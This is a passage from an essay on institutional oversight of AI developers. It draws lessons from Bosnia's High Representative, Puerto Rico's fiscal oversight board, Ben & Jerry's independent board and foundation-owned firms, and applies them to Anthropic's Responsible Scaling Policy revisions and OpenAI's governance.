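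Those governments did not agree on a successor in June (Xinhua's *International body fails to agree on new BiH High Representative*, 2026). Katić's *Diplomatska ofanziva Evrope u BiH uoči izbora visokog predstavnika* reports that France, Germany and Britain wanted to keep the office and its full powers, while the United States wanted Bosnian leaders to make the decisions. An American diplomat, Louis Crishock, was still acting High Representative after Bosnia's October elections and said he would exercise the full mandate until the governments agreed (N1's *Acting High Representative Louis Crishock urges Bosnia's leaders to tackle reforms*). Russia replied that the Dayton agreement does not provide for an acting High Representative, according to Novosti's *Šta su Rusi poručili u UN za Republiku Srpsku i BiH*.

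Crishock may be able to impose a law, but people disagree about whether he has the right to. The High Representative's authority has always come from foreign governments, so disagreement among those governments weakens it even if no Bosnian's opinion changes.

### Puerto Rico's oversight board

In Puerto Rico, an outside board can overrule elected officials on public money. The US Congress created the Financial Oversight and Management Board in 2016 through a law called PROMESA, after the island could not repay debts of more than $70 billion. The board has seven voting members. The president chooses one freely and normally picks the other six from lists that congressional leaders draw up. The governor has a seat but no vote, and only one of the seven must live or mainly work on the island. Residents of Puerto Rico cannot vote for president, and their one delegate in Congress cannot vote on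 the passage of laws.

The island's long-term fiscal plan and yearly budget need the board's approval. If the governor and legislature do not produce a budget that the board accepts, the board can impose its own. It can also ask a court to annul laws that conflict with the plan, as it did with a 2022 law that restored some workers' rights. PROMESA forbids the governor and legislature from supervising the board.

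Investors challenged the board because the Senate had not confirmed its members, a step the Constitution requires for important federal officers. In *Financial Oversight and Management Board for Puerto Rico v. Aurelius Investment* (2020), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the challenge. The court's opinion reasoned that the members' duties were mainly local, so they were not federal officers in the relevant sense. The members therefore count as local officials, though local people cannot choose them. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with the outcome but questioned whether Congress could still impose such officials on an island to which it had granted self-government. The ruling settled that the appointments were lawful but did not resolve the question of input legitimacy.

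The later dispute was over who could remove the members. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed six of the seven, although PROMESA allows removal only for cause. Three of them sued, and in October a federal judge ordered their reinstatement while the case continued. At the time, the board was handling the bankruptcy of the island's power company, whose bondholders wanted far more than the board had offered. Whatever Trump's motives were, the dismissals showed Puerto Ricans that the people overruling their government could lose their jobs for reasons unrelated to the island's voters.

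In 2022 the board completed a restructuring that reduced about $33 billion of claims against the central government to about $7.4 billion. The island's politicians probably could not have done this alone, because PROMESA also created the bankruptcy procedure that made it possible.

### Why settle what an outsider will settle for you?

An override can produce decisions that local politicians could not reach, but it also gives them less reason to try. The Venice Commission warned that Bosnian leaders had no incentive to make painful compromises when they knew the High Representative could impose the law. After the 2000 elections, according to Knaus and Martin, important parties agreed to join a government only if the High Representative took charge of the most controversial economic and social policies. Ashdown admitted that dismissals had a similar effect, because each one reduced the pressure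 to build courts and parliaments that could deal with bad officials on their own.

This makes it hard to know when to end the override powers. In July 2026 Christian Schmidt said his successor must keep them until Bosnian politicians were ready to pass national laws, according to Dnevni avaz's *Šmit otkrio zašto je stvarno napustio BiH* (2026). If the powers are part of the reason politicians do not pass those laws, they may never be ready. But there are explanations for Bosnia's deadlock besides dependency. *The High Representative in Bosnia-Herzegovina* (2022) attributes the deadlock to the lack of cooperation among the three main ethnic groups, which would have existed without any outsider.

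The best evidence for the dependency argument comes from decisions that the outsider could not make alone. The High Representative could not transfer powers from Bosnia's two halves to the national government without their consent, and Bosnian leaders did agree to reforms of defence and taxation. In Puerto Rico, the debt plan needed new bonds that the legislature had to authorise. In 2021 lawmakers refused to authorise them unless the board dropped its proposed pension cuts, which it did. In both places local politicians bargained seriously when their agreement was required, though they were also under heavy outside pressure.

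Nobody has tested whether managers at an AI developer would respond like Bosnian politicians, so any answer is an inference. It probably depends on the type of power. Bosnian politicians who refused to compromise often got the law anyway and avoided the blame for it. If an overseer vetoes a release, managers have nothing to sell, so they have a strong reason to fix the problem. If the overseer wrote the safety plan itself, they would lose that reason. They could propose the fastest release they liked, wait for corrections, and tell investors that the overseer had caused the delay.

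As a partial remedy, Ashdown promised not to use his powers to enact the laws Bosnia needed to join the European Union, so those laws would pass only if the Bosnian authorities passed them. An AI overseer could likewise reject an inadequate safety plan and explain what was wrong with it, but leave the developer to write a better one.

The High Representative overruled people whom Bosnians had elected, whereas the public did not elect a developer's managers. Overruling a company therefore takes less away from democracy than overruling a parliament. But an overseer still needs some claim to represent the public, because otherwise one unelected group is replacing another.

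### Four possible overseers of an AI developer

| Overseer | Say for those affected | Procedure | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-selecting trustees | None | Private rules at Anthropic | No financial stake, but dependent on others for technical evidence |
| Nonprofit board | Indirect, through state attorneys general | A legal duty to a public mission, but few published decisions | Can halt a release, but gains when the company does |
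| State official | Voters in one state or country | Usually open to review by courts and legislatures | Can compel obedience, but may pursue other aims |
| Body of affected groups | Direct, for groups with seats | Largely untested | Knows the harms, but would need technical staff |

The best defence of self-selecting trustees is that, like judges, they are independent. Nobody expects a judge to win an election before ruling against a powerful company. But judges apply laws that others wrote, publish their reasons, and can be overruled by a higher court. Anthropic's trustees choose their successors and work under an agreement that outsiders cannot read. If they made a serious mistake, the people it harmed would have no way to correct them.

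A nonprofit board has a legal duty to the public, and an attorney general can go to court if the board neglects it. The OpenAI Foundation therefore has a better claim to act for outsiders than a group of trustees with no such supervisor. The Foundation's main weakness is that most of its directors also sit on the company's board, so they would be overruling themselves. Its official beneficiaries, all of humanity, also have no way to tell it what they want.

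Of the four, only a state official answers to a whole electorate, either directly or through an elected superior. Voters can remove a government that allows the release of a dangerous model or blocks a useful one. But the electorate is much smaller than the population a frontier model can affect. A user in Brazil would see an American official who switches off a model much as a Bosnian sees the High Representative, as a foreigner who answers to other people's voters.

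A body of affected groups has the strongest claim on input. Sahoo and colleagues argue that such groups also know details of how a system harms people that outside experts would miss if consulted. They concede that hostile actors might capture a veto body.

Bosnia suggests that giving powers to named groups can lead to abuse and exclude other people. Its constitution gives Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs their own vetoes to protect their "vital interests". In the mainly Bosniak and Croat half of the country, two-thirds of a group's delegates in the upper house could declare any issue vital. The Venice Commission thought this invited abuse, and that the High Representative had to impose laws partly because there were so many ways to block them. People who belonged to none of the three groups could not stand for the national presidency. A veto body for AI would have the same two problems if its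 groups could define their own interests without limit, or if its list of groups left out people whom a model harmed.

No overseer does well on all three sources of legitimacy, but different bodies could supply them at different times. A legislature, after hearing from affected groups, could decide in advance how much risk is acceptable. A smaller expert body could then apply that limit to each model. The public would have a say in the standard, and the experts could still act within days. This would work less well for dangers nobody foresaw when the legislature voted.

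### Safeguards and what they cost

Narrow grounds would have helped most in Bosnia. Knaus and Martin want emergency powers to depend on concrete facts that others can verify, such as armed militias, rather than on general aims such as reform. The Venice Commission also wanted a precise list of the offences that could lead to dismissal. For an AI overseer, the grounds might be that a model failed a test of whether it helps with biological weapons, or escaped from a closed test environment. But when something new goes wrong, an overseer with narrow grounds must either wait for new authority or stretch the old grounds.

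Published reasons let outsiders judge whether an overseer applied its own rules. In 2000 the High Representative removed the head of Bosnia's financial police, citing the effect of his appointment on corruption investigations but producing no further evidence. The man could hardly defend himself against such a general charge. Unlike Meta's Oversight Board, an AI overseer would have to omit dangerous details from its published reasons, but it could give the full version to people with security clearance.

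Court review causes more delay. The Venice Commission proposed that a panel of independent lawyers approve each dismissal in advance until courts could take over, and it suggested international experts for the panel because many files were confidential. Prior approval suits a dismissal, which can usually wait. It is less suited to halting an AI release, because the model could be out before the panel met. Review would have to come after the halt, so some releases would be delayed without justification. A legislature can also easily leave review out, as in PROMESA, which bars federal trial courts from hearing challenges to the board's approval of plans and budgets.

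Fixed terms protect overseers from whoever appointed them, but only if somebody enforces the terms. Puerto Rico's board members serve three years, yet those who were dismissed still had to sue. Regular turnover also has drawbacks for AI oversight, since each new member must learn the technology and becomes another person who knows the developer's secrets.

An expiry date forces supporters of a power to justify it again. Knaus and Martin take their model from Machiavelli's account of the Roman dictator, whose emergency powers lasted at most six months. In October 2026 the British peer Christopher Geidt proposed a final High Representative with one task and a clear deadline (Klix.ba's *Britanski lord predlaže kako zatvoriti OHR* (2026)). PROMESA uses conditions instead of a date. The board ends once the island has had four balanced budgets in a row and can borrow at reasonable rates, but the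 board itself must certify this.

If an overseer's powers have a deadline, opponents can wait it out. A developer, for example, could hold back a contested model until the powers expired. Expiry also best suits emergencies that fade, as the danger of renewed war in Bosnia did for many years. The risks from AI may grow as models improve, so a public vote every few years on whether to renew the overseer's powers might work better than a final deadline.

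## What makes a division of authority last?

A promise is weak if its maker can rewrite it later, because others will trust it less from the start. Economists call this the commitment problem. An AI developer can reduce it by giving someone else the power to refuse changes to its rules. But if nobody can change the rules at all, any mistake in them will last as long as the company does.

### Rules that need two sides to change

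The standard example is England after the revolution of 1688. In *Constitutions and Commitment*, North and Weingast (1989) asked why people became more willing to lend to the English government. Earlier kings had sometimes forced their subjects to lend and then failed to repay them on time. After the revolution, Parliament gained firm control over taxes, and kings found it harder to dismiss judges. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, which North and Weingast took as a sign that lenders trusted the new arrangement.

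That evidence is weaker than it looks. War with France gave the government more reason to borrow, and Sussman and Yafeh (2006) found in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt* that its interest rates stayed high for decades. But the theory doesn't depend on how quickly lenders came to trust the government. The King and Parliament could still correct mistakes by changing the rules together, but either could refuse a change, and people with money to lend had a voice in Parliament. For an AI developer, the equivalent test is whether the people who would lose from weaker oversight, or someone acting for them, can block it.

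A developer that can change its own rules will be tempted to break a costly promise when:

Gain from breaking the promise > loss of trust + cost of changing the rule

Suppose that keeping a promise to delay a model costs a company $1 billion in sales, while breaking it would lose the company $2 billion of business, so the company keeps its promise. If the market grows tenfold and the penalty for breaking the promise stays at $2 billion, the delay costs $10 billion and the company breaks its promise, even if its managers care about safety as much as before. A veto held by an outsider is more likely to last, provided the outsider doesn't profit from the release.

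### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require, and said the company would pause if those safeguards weren't ready. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, quote Anthropic's description of the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection. They also point to an escape clause, which in the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The second version let it lower its safeguards if a rival was passing the same threshold without equivalent ones.

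Version 3 took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the pledge, though it kept the safeguards already in place. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose such changes for the board to approve. The Trust could not block this change, and its appointees did not yet have a majority on the board. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, had advocated it for about a year.

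Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives several reasons:

- **Unclear thresholds.** Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But a long laboratory trial did not clearly show that the risk was high, which left the company with a weak case for asking others to act.
- **Little help from governments.** Anthropic had hoped that governments would respond as models became more capable, but they put competitiveness and growth first.
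- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach.** The company cited research that called the strictest standard for protecting a model's weights "currently not possible".

*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic's current text, also argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen".

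Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues more generally against rigid promises. A company that guesses wrongly about the future may have to spend heavily on measures that barely improve safety, and its staff may start to follow the letter of the rules rather than their purpose. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because the admission could trigger a pause. Karnofsky wrote that "it should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons", but did not think every policy should be hard to change.

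This is a sensible aim, but someone has to judge which reasons are bad. At Anthropic, the people who judged this also ran the company that the pledge was supposed to restrain. Critics made much the same point in the comments on Karnofsky's essay on LessWrong, an online forum. One argued that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the commitment at any time. The same critic recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving this impression, but noted that the company had always been able to revise the policy.

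Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, but came to prefer it to a promise to pause that they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to keep. Anthropic published more in return for weakening its policy, but Williams and Freund worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs without doing the same.

Two narrower promises to delay remain. One applies if Anthropic is clearly ahead in building a model that could automate AI research, and lasts only while it keeps that lead. The other applies if all its close competitors can show that they have contained catastrophic risk and Anthropic has yet to match them. The policy also gives the Trust something close to a veto in one situation. If Anthropic wants to go ahead largely because other companies' models already pose similar risks, both the board and the Trust must approve its risk report. But the board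 can delete this rule after only consulting the Trust, while the charter protects the Trust's right to elect directors much more strongly.

In November 2026 Anthropic delayed training its next model and paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei announced this 11 days after the company's stock-market debut and called the delays "costly". He described the training delay as a precaution rather than a response to a particular danger. So a company can evidently show restraint without a binding promise, but Anthropic can also end the pause whenever it likes.

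### Ben & Jerry's

The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's had a stronger safeguard than a company policy, because a contract protected its independence. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000, the founders insisted on an independent board with authority over the brand's social mission, and Unilever ran the business.

In 2021 Ben & Jerry's said it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Unilever then arranged to sell the brand's rights in Israel to a local businessman, who would keep the ice cream on sale there. Fortune (2022) reported that Ben & Jerry's sued to block the deal, arguing that it violated the 2000 agreement. The two sides settled in 2022.

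Ben & Jerry's independent board sued Unilever again in 2024, accusing it of blocking public statements on subjects such as the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and President Trump's policies. Unilever denied this. Jerry Greenfield, one of the brand's founders, left in September 2025 after 47 years. Chapman (2025) reports in *Jerry of Ben & Jerry’s quits, claiming Unilever has destroyed ‘independence’* that Greenfield thought Unilever had stifled the brand's freedom to speak.

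In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream business as the Magnum Ice Cream Company, keeping a 19.9% stake. The new owner emptied the independent board within weeks:

1. It removed the chair, Anuradha Mittal, whom it accused of "serious misconduct". VCPost's *Ben & Jerry's Board Reduced to Two Directors After Magnum's Misconduct Allegations* (2026) reports that Magnum cited an audit of the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a charity that the brand funds, which had raised concerns about conflicts of interest.
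2. It introduced a nine-year limit on directors' service and applied it retroactively, which forced out two more long-serving directors.
3. It told three others to complete training, accept new eligibility rules and sign what the board called an "allegiance pledge", or face removal, according to Insurance Journal's *Ben & Jerry’s Board Says More Directors Face Removal* (2025). They did not certify Magnum's new code of conduct and left on 1 January 2026.

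Ben & Jerry's board fell from eight members to two, according to CFO Brew's *Magnum Ice Cream trims Ben & Jerry’s board* (2026). One of the two was Ben & Jerry's chief executive, and Unilever had appointed the other. Magnum said it would find new independent directors, but the departed directors went to court to contest its right to do so, as Marrow reported for Reuters. They also alleged that Magnum had changed the bylaws so that the board could meet without any independent directors, according to ConfectioneryNews' *Inside Magnum and Ben & Jerry’s legal battle* (2026).

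On 21 August 2026 a federal judge, P. Kevin Castel, dismissed seven of the ten claims in Ben & Jerry's suit against Unilever, and part of an eighth. Insurance Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Suit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reports that the agreement's "plain meaning" did not let the independent directors or the Foundation sue on the company's behalf, even over who sat on the board. The directors could still challenge the new eligibility rules and sue in their own names over payments they say Unilever missed under the 2022 settlement. Magnum welcomed the ruling but acknowledged that it did not settle the merits of the remaining claims (Mishra, *Magnum welcomes pruning of Ben & Jerry's lawsuit*, 2026).

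| Power | What happened |
|---|---|
| Defining the scope of the social mission | The board and Unilever disagreed over the West Bank, and settled before a court could decide |
| Budget | The Foundation says the owner stopped funding due under the 2000 agreement |
| Appointments | The owner changed the eligibility rules and emptied the board |
| Enforcement in court | The directors and the Foundation could not sue on the company's behalf |

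The dispute began with a disagreement over scope, and the loss of funding hurt the Foundation. But the independent board lost its members because the owner could rewrite the eligibility rules. The board could not undo this because it had little power to enforce the agreement. The right to sue over the removals belonged to Ben & Jerry's itself, which Magnum controls, so in practice Magnum would have had to let its own subsidiary sue it.

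An AI developer could avoid both failures fairly easily. Its charter could fix the eligibility rules for overseers and require the overseers' consent to any change. It could also name someone outside the company, such as a foundation or a state official, who may sue if the company breaks the rules. A right to sue would still be of little use without money for lawyers. Ben Cohen, the other founder, told Fortune (2026) that a much larger opponent has the advantage in court, so he has turned to campaigning and threatened a wider boycott of Magnum's brands.

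### Companies owned by foundations

When the founders of Ben & Jerry's sold the company, they tried to protect its mission by contract. A founder can instead give control to a foundation, which has no owners and cannot be bought. The foundation is then the company's controlling owner, so it doesn't need to sue one to protect the mission. This arrangement is common in Denmark, where foundations control the brewer Carlsberg and the drug company Novo Nordisk. The founder cannot take the gift back, and a state agency supervises the foundation.

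Foundation-owned companies seem to last unusually long. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners*, compared Danish companies with different kinds of owner. Foundations kept their companies longer than other owners, and the companies changed managers less often and borrowed more cautiously. An often-quoted estimate from this research puts a foundation-owned company's chance of surviving 40 years at about 60%, compared with about 10% for other companies.

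Ownership may explain only part of that gap. Founders rarely set up a foundation to own a failing business, and founders who choose foundation ownership may be more patient or cautious than others. The comparison also has no arbitrary cutoff date like the one that made the German study of worker directors so convincing. And it measures the survival of companies, which can outlive their original purpose by decades.

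The Novo Nordisk Foundation's voting control of Novo Nordisk let it overhaul the company's board in 2025. The company was losing ground to Eli Lilly in the market for weight-loss drugs, and its share price had fallen by more than half from its peak. The foundation wanted to change the board faster and more thoroughly than the directors did. It held about 77% of the votes, so the directors could not win. In October the chair, Helge Lund, and six other directors announced that they would leave. The foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, became chair of the company in November.

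A foundation with most of the votes can replace a company's board within weeks, whereas the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's had no such power over their owner. But the Novo Nordisk Foundation used this power to make Novo Nordisk compete better, and an AI developer's foundation could likewise replace directors for being too slow to release models. Having the same person chair both the foundation's and the company's boards also makes it harder for one to check the other, and critics have found this problem at OpenAI.

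### Four causes of failure and their remedies

A company can easily weaken an overseer that depends on it for money and information, even without changing the overseer's formal powers. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, found this problem in OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. The chief executive appointed its members, and the board relied on the group for the information it needed to check the chief executive. Caputo proposes a separate fund, protection from dismissal, and a rule that the board must approve the group's members.

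The model for these remedies is the Federal Reserve, whose governors have 14-year terms and whose income doesn't depend on Congress. The experience of Meta's Oversight Board suggests that a separate fund helps, but only if it covers many years in advance. An overseer also needs staff who can examine the evidence themselves, because money alone won't secure information. Even a regulator with legal powers got poor reports from Credit Suisse. Nobody has tested how much difference such staff would make at an AI developer.

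Capture, in which overseers come to serve the company, is harder to prevent. The usual remedies are term limits and appointments that management does not control. Experience with American research ethics boards supports the second, since institutions often chose "community" members with close ties to the institution. Nine years is an ordinary term limit, and Britain's corporate governance code treats longer service as a possible threat to a director's independence. But term limits can backfire. At Ben & Jerry's, a retroactive limit helped the owner remove resistant directors. A limit should therefore be in the rules from the start, and any later change should apply only to new members.

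Staff and investors can also defeat an overseer by leaving, as OpenAI's board learned in November 2023. Foundation control helps with investors, who can lower the share price by selling but cannot take over the company. A Delaware court ruled in 2026 that directors of a public benefit corporation do not have the usual duty to get shareholders the best price when control changes hands (Fenwick, *Delaware Court of Chancery Exempts PBC Directors from Revlon Duties*, 2026). The directors can now turn down a high offer from a buyer who would abandon the company's public purpose.

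No ownership structure can make researchers stay, so an overseer has to give them less reason to leave by using its milder powers first and explaining its decisions. Staff did not revolt after the two delays OpenAI's SSC requested, but that is weak evidence, and a long delay might provoke more opposition.

Pressure from competitors contributed to the end of Anthropic's pledge, and a better-designed board could not have removed that pressure. A developer can make its promises conditional on what rivals do, as Anthropic now does. This makes the promises easier to keep but lets the least careful company influence everyone else's standards. A law that binds all developers would address competitive pressure more directly, at least within the country that passed it. No country has yet imposed a general pause or speed limit on its AI developers, so the evidence for such a law is mostly the failure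 of voluntary promises.

### Can private structures resist the pull of profit?

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 note in the Harvard Law Review, doubts that a division of authority at an AI developer can last. "Amoral drift" is a term the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales used for the way a socially minded company can slide towards pure profit-seeking. The note argues that AI developers depend heavily on a few top researchers and on the technology companies that supply money and computing power. Both can push a developer towards profit even without votes, so redistributing votes alone leaves much of the pressure in place.

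Caputo reports that Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, is also sceptical, arguing that the chief executive will get rid of any internal safety team unless the company's basic structure contains a power strong enough to counter him. Caputo thinks private structures are worth strengthening, but mainly to supplement regulation. He admits that safety teams this independent would slow decisions and use up resources. American courts have also become less friendly to independent agencies, so Caputo's model is under attack in the country it comes from.

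In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, Fan and Nguyen (2025) studied OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and concluded that the unusual structures these companies had invented were full of conflicts of interest. They propose amending corporate law to require every AI start-up to have a safety committee on its board.

If the law only required a committee to exist, investors' allies could fill every seat, as they could on Carter's proposed oversight board. The law would also have to specify who chooses the members, what they can block and who can sue if the company ignores them. The emptying of Ben & Jerry's board is a good argument for including all three, because a board can lose its independence and still exist.

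The case for voluntary design is that companies can try out a safeguard years before a legislature would agree to it. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Amodei is an executive who benefits from this account. Williams and Freund provide better evidence, counting 11 other companies that adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic did and noting that such frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU.

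Softer promises can produce results too. Anthropic now publishes safety goals that it does not treat as binding. One was to build an internal system that found ways around its safeguards at least as well as its public reward programme did. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished in October, almost three months early. But Anthropic chose the goal and judged its own success, and meeting the goal did not require it to give up a profitable release.

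Amodei himself now wants legislation, so the two sides disagree mainly about how far to rely on companies until it passes. Voluntary rules seem most useful for developing safeguards and persuading others to copy them. They are much less reliable when following them would lose a company a great deal of money while its rivals carried on. When lawmakers copy a voluntary rule, they may leave out the costly part. California's SB 53, for example, does not require developers to promise a pause.
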